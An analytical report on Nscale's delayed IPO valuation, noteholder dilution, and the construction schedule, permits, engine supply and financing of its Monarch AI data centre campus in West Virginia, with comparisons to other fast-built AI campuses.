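A lower valuation would be expensive for existing shareholders, partly because of the notes Nscale sold in September. According to Forkast, the notes convert into shares at a "double-digit" discount to the listing price, with the conversion price capped at a company valuation of $30 billion. If the discount is 15% and applies to the whole $3.36 billion, the noteholders would receive shares worth about $3.95 billion.

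| | Listing at $35 billion | Listing at $17.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Noteholders' share of Nscale | 11% | 23% |
| New investors' share, for $3 billion | 9% | 17% |
| Left for existing shareholders | 80% | 60% |

The delay also matters for borrowing. Lenders usually find a listed company easier to assess because it publishes regular accounts and can sell more shares quickly. Eastmoney's sources expect the listing to raise money from shares and give Nscale access to a wider range of loans.

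### Is Nscale worth $35 billion?

A $35 billion valuation would be about 125 times Nscale's annual revenue, based on the first half of 2026, but only about twice the $18 billion a year in its contracts. The valuation therefore depends almost entirely on whether Nscale can build what it has sold.

Some commentators doubt that Nscale can finance the campus. The Information's *How Nscale’s Unbuilt Data Centers Undercut Its $35 Billion IPO Pitch* calls the company "puny" and a relative newcomer. The Week's *Nscale’s $35bn IPO* (2026) describes its potential as untested. Only 2.5% of the contract value was active in August, and two customers account for most of the rest, so one late project could affect a large part of it. Microsoft's withdrawal from Loughton added to these doubts because it showed investors that a signed contract does not guarantee revenue. Wheatley wrote that the withdrawal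 could put the listing at risk.

Nscale doubled its active chips and opened two more sites in two and a half months. The loans for Texas and North Carolina both received investment-grade ratings, so at least one rating agency found the risk acceptable at sites with suitable contracts. Nscale's take-or-pay contracts protect its income once it has delivered the capacity.

This evidence is more persuasive for Nscale's smaller sites than for Monarch. Filling a rented building with chips does not show that an operator can build a 2-gigawatt power plant, and the August loans total $3 billion, a tenth of what Anthropic's building needs.

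Cape Fear Advisors values Nscale's contracts at $16 billion if Nscale delivers them, and argues that any higher price assumes Monarch will find customers and financing. By that reasoning, the investors who suggested $16–19 billion were already including some value for the empty buildings. Even $16 billion may be too high, because Anthropic's contract makes up 43% of the total and Nscale has yet to finance the building that contract depends on.

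## How far has construction got, and can the dates be met?

In late September 2026 Nscale was still preparing the ground at Monarch and had not started on the buildings. It could still switch on a first batch of computers at the end of 2027, but early 2028 is more likely, mainly because the gas plant does not yet have its air permit. The target of 2 gigawatts by mid-2028 depends on finding more customers, and 8 gigawatts by 2031 is very unlikely.

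### The site from spring to winter

According to measuredai, the developers applied in January 2026 for state approval to prepare an 80.8-acre pad for the power plant and received it in March. Clearing started in April. Cleanview confirmed the clearing from satellite images but reported no buildings or generators under construction.

The summer's floods caused Nscale some delay. The state's environmental regulator ordered drainage repairs in July. It also found that Nscale had started work in another part of the site before installing the required sediment controls, and stopped all earth-moving there until its inspectors had checked the controls (WVDEP (2026)). The date that work resumed is not public.

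Work continued elsewhere on the site. A photograph in West Virginia Public Broadcasting's *As Data Centers Eye W.Va., Local Communities Feel Overlooked* shows a bulldozer shaping an earth bank beside the neighbouring houses on 21 July. The bank is meant to prevent more flooding. By then 60% of the neighbourhood's homeowners had agreed to sell to the developers, which would be about 32 of the 53 houses, up from ten in early June.

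In the most recent detailed account of the site, from 20 September, site manager Jason Bechtle told Jenkins that crews were continuing with civil work (earthworks, drainage and roads) and "nearing the point where we'll be going vertical". He added that everything was going well. Local news since then has been about flooding, chestnut trees and pollution, so it is hard to tell whether any part of a building was standing by early December. Nscale describes all 1.38 gigawatts of the first phase as "currently under construction", which overstates progress if most of that work is still earthmoving.

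Nscale does not appear to have named a main building contractor. The companies publicly linked to the construction are mostly suppliers, such as Caterpillar and Hope Gas. The president of Powell Industries, which makes switchgear (equipment that connects and protects electrical circuits), visited in April with the chief executives of Caterpillar and Babcock & Wilcox. Nscale has advertised a job fair for construction and operating staff, with Marshall University and other colleges offering training.

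### The dates have already moved

The developers' forecasts for first power have varied by more than a year.

| Date of forecast | First power or computing | Full 2 GW |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 (AIPCorp) | Power in 2026 | 2027 |
| March 2026 (Nscale) | Computing in late 2027 | First half of 2028 |
| April 2026 (Nscale's energy chief) | Power in early 2027 | Early 2027 |

The January forecast appears in Construction Owners' *Caterpillar Powers Monarch AI Campus in West Virginia* (2026). The April forecast comes from Daniel Shapiro, who said construction was "weeks away" and should be finished by the end of the year, as Ross reported in *Construction ‘weeks away,’ Mason County data center operational in early 2027*.

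Shapiro's date was never realistic for the whole plant, because Caterpillar's deliveries were due to run until August 2027. Even on schedule, Nscale would have had about 360 engines, or 0.9 gigawatts, by the end of January. He may have meant that the first engines would start then. The March dates are the ones to judge Nscale by, because they are in its formal announcement and allow time for the engines to arrive.

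### What has to happen before the first computers run

If Nscale opens the first building one wing at a time, the first wing will need 72 engines, a gas supply, a finished hall with cooling, about 500 racks of chips, and time for testing.

| Step | Planned for | Latest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Air permit | Not given | Under review in late November 2026 |
| Engines | September 2026 to August 2027 | Ordered; no delivery announced |
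| Gas pipeline | End of 2026 | Work began in April; one permit was still pending in mid-2026 |
| First building | Not given | About to start on 20 September 2026 |
| Cooling | With the building | Designed |
| Chips | From late 2027 | NVIDIA is shipping this type in volume, but Nscale lacks the money for Monarch's |
| Testing | Before the customer pays | Not started |

The air permit is the step most likely to determine the date. Under the Clean Air Act, a company cannot build a major source of pollution until it has a permit. Nscale can level the ground and store engines, but it cannot install them until then. In 2025 the federal Environmental Protection Agency began to interpret this rule more loosely for parts of a site that emit nothing. That may help with the data halls but not with the power plant.

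If Nscale needs nine months to install and test the first 72 engines, and then three months to install and test the computers, it would need the permit by the end of December 2026 to finish by 31 December 2027. The state still has to publish its draft decision, take comments for 30 days and answer them, so the earliest realistic date for the permit is about February 2027. The first computers would then start in February 2028, or in late April 2028 if the state took the full year that federal law allows.

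Nine months is an assumption, and Nscale might be faster because it would be installing the same small unit 72 times. If six months were enough, a February permit would allow a start in November 2027. A late 2027 start is therefore still possible, but only if the permit comes promptly and installation is quick.

The construction schedule also has almost no spare time. The building's first wing would have to be ready for racks by the end of September 2027, a year after Bechtle said building work was near. Nscale could hire more crews to make up a construction delay, but it can do little to speed up the state's review. A shortage of money could delay either, since Nscale has not yet raised the $30 billion this building needs.

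The chestnut grove should not delay the first building. The governor plans to move the trees in late 2027, so Nscale apparently does not need that ground before then.

### Can Caterpillar deliver 72 engines a month?

The planned rate is more than two engines a day. By the end of November 2026, Caterpillar should have delivered 216, enough for three of the campus's 12 wings.

Caterpillar does not publish how many G3520Ks it makes, so this rate can't be checked directly. Other customers also expect it to build them in large numbers. In August 2025 it agreed to help supply 4 gigawatts from the same model for a data centre campus that the developer Joule planned in Utah. At 2.5 megawatts each, that would take 1,600 engines, nearly twice Monarch's order. Caterpillar also said in 2025 that it would roughly double its capacity for large engines by about 2030, which suggests that its factories already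 could not meet demand.

measuredai treats the engine deliveries as the real schedule for first power. They probably matter less than that for the first building, which needs 288 engines. At the planned rate those would all arrive by the end of December 2026. At half the rate they would arrive by the end of April 2027, still in time for installation over the summer. The later buildings are more exposed, because at half the rate the last engines would not arrive until August 2028, after the deadline for 2 gigawatts.

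Paying for the engines should be less of an obstacle than paying for the chips, because Caterpillar's finance company is helping to fund the engine purchase, measuredai reports.

### Will the gas arrive in time?

Hope Gas planned to lay 30 miles of pipe between April and December 2026, a little over three miles a month. That is an ordinary pace for a pipeline crew on easy ground, but this route crosses streams, where crews have to dam the water and pump it around the trench. The project would disturb up to 556.5 acres and is expected to employ about 600 people.

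The line was probably still unfinished by the autumn. Jordan Charbonneau, a farmer in Putnam County, was still expecting it to cross her land after the county's September resolution.

A delay of a few months to Hope Gas's pipeline would do little harm. Nscale cannot test engines until it has permission to install them, so it is unlikely to need much gas before the summer of 2027. Even if Hope Gas missed its target by half a year, the pipeline could still be ready for the first engines.

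### Nscale's record at its own sites

Nscale has not yet built anything close to Monarch's size. SiliconANGLE reports that the company opened its first data centre only in 2025, in Norway, and was building in more than a dozen places by 2026. Nscale rents space for several of these, including in Slough, Iceland and North Carolina, according to Computer Weekly's *AI factory builder Nscale announces another $2bn of funding*.

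Loughton, in England, is the closest test of how well Nscale meets its dates on a site it is developing itself. Nscale first expected to open it in the fourth quarter of 2026 and later moved this to the first quarter of 2027, according to a Times article quoted by Wikiwand. In July the company learned that its 90-megawatt grid connection would not be ready for a 2027 opening, as Pratty reported in *Nscale’s £2bn UK data centre hit by grid delays* (2026). It was then talking to Bloom Energy, a Californian fuel-cell maker, about generating power on site instead. By October the expected date for grid power had moved to the 2030s, and Microsoft had left the project. Monarch does not need the grid, but its dates also depend on an approval that Nscale does not control.

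Some evidence suggests that Nscale can meet the dates. For example, it started its first Vera Rubin rack early. Nidhi Chappell, its president of AI infrastructure, used to run AI infrastructure at Microsoft. She told The Information that Nscale had "the experience and the recipe to scale". That experience should help more with the computers than with the power plant, which is the part of Monarch most likely to be late.

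### How quickly have others built?

Other companies have built AI data centres quickly, including some that generated their own power from gas. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, is the best-known example. In May 2024 Musk told investors that he wanted a large computer running by autumn 2025. By September 2024 xAI had 100,000 GPUs working in Memphis, about a year early. The site used about 150 megawatts, as much as one wing at Monarch.

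xAI began work on a second, much larger site in Memphis in March 2025, supplied by gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Musk announced in January 2026 that it was the first training cluster to reach a gigawatt. The research group Epoch AI estimated from satellite images that its cooling equipment could support only about 350 megawatts at the time.

The Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a better guide to how long the buildings might take because the developer, Crusoe, started on empty land. Crusoe broke ground in June 2024 and planned to have power in the first two buildings in the first half of 2025. Oracle began installing racks in June 2025, and OpenAI was using the computers by September.

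| Campus | Time from start to use | Approximate size | Advantage over Monarch |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Memphis | Under 6 months | 150 MW | Existing factory, mobile turbines |
| xAI, second Memphis site | 10 months | 350 MW | Existing warehouse, mobile turbines |
| Abilene, first two buildings | 15 months | 200 MW | Grid power |

If Nscale started its first building in October 2026 and matched Abilene's pace, the computers would be in use by January 2028. This is close to the promised date, and Nscale would have to build a power plant in the same period.

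xAI's speed is less relevant. It avoided waiting for permanent power by bringing in turbines on trailers, many of which it ran before it had air permits, on the argument that they were temporary. It faced legal challenges as a result. Nscale has ordered permanent engines and applied for a full permit, so it cannot easily take the same shortcut.

Project Jupiter, a very large AI campus in southern New Mexico with its own gas-fuelled power, had its air permit put on hold by a court after an environmental group challenged it. *NM Supreme Court lifts stay on Project Jupiter permit* (Salas, 2026) reports that the state's Supreme Court unanimously lifted the hold and rejected the challenge on 17 September 2026. More than 2,700 construction workers had been on the site by the beginning of that month, according to *The work came home* (Oracle, 2026). The legal fight evidently did not stop construction,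 but if opponents appeal at Monarch, a similar hold there could leave Nscale with finished halls and no electricity.

### Two gigawatts by the middle of 2028

With a permit in February 2027, Nscale would have 16 months to install all 864 engines by the end of June 2028:

864 ÷ 16 = 54 engines a month

That is slower than Caterpillar's planned deliveries, but each engine also needs a foundation, catalysts, pipes and wiring. Nscale would be building three very large data centres at the same time.

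Nscale may have no reason to work that fast. Until it finds customers for the second and third buildings, installing their 576 engines would require money it has not yet raised. It could store the engines or sell them, and selling should not be difficult while engines are scarce. If customers sign in early 2027, the full 2 gigawatts could be running in late 2028 or 2029. Otherwise the first phase may stay at a third of its planned size for some time.

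### Eight gigawatts by 2031

The full campus is still mostly an ambition, as a comparison with the first phase shows.

| | First 2.16 GW | Remaining 5.84 GW |
|---|---|---|
| State microgrid certificate | Yes | Yes, if it fits on the same 2,250 acres |
| Air permit | Applied for in April 2026 | No known application |
| Engines | Ordered | Planned |
| Gas | Pipeline under construction | Needs more pipeline capacity |
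| Customers | Anthropic, for a third | None announced |

In April, Shapiro gave Ross no timeline for a second phase, although Nscale had named 2031 only weeks earlier. The company's project page now describes the 8 gigawatts as "potential".

Shapiro also said that 6.7 of the 8 gigawatts would go to computing. This figure is probably the power that the whole campus would draw, including cooling. The first phase would draw 1.8 gigawatts from 2.16 gigawatts of engines, and the same proportion gives:

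8 × 1.8 ÷ 2.16 ≈ 6.7 GW

The computers themselves would then use about 5 gigawatts, 11 times what Anthropic has taken.

Money is a much bigger problem than making the engines, because about 56 engines a month from mid-2028 would be enough. Nscale now puts its investment at more than $69 billion, apparently for the first phase, including the computers. At that rate, the full campus would cost about $250 billion.

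Kelly Allen, who directs the West Virginia Center on Budget and Policy, told West Virginia Public Broadcasting that developers usually announce the largest possible version of a project, which can take years or decades to build if it is built at all. She said that whether a project goes ahead is "kind of like a coin flip", and that reaching full size is even less likely. Monarch has got further than many announced projects because it has a signed customer and crews on the site, but these are evidence only for its first phase.

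To finish by 2031, Nscale would probably have to apply for the next air permit by 2028 and have secured customers and a larger gas supply by about the same time. It would make those commitments just as the first building opened, before it had much evidence that the power plant was reliable.
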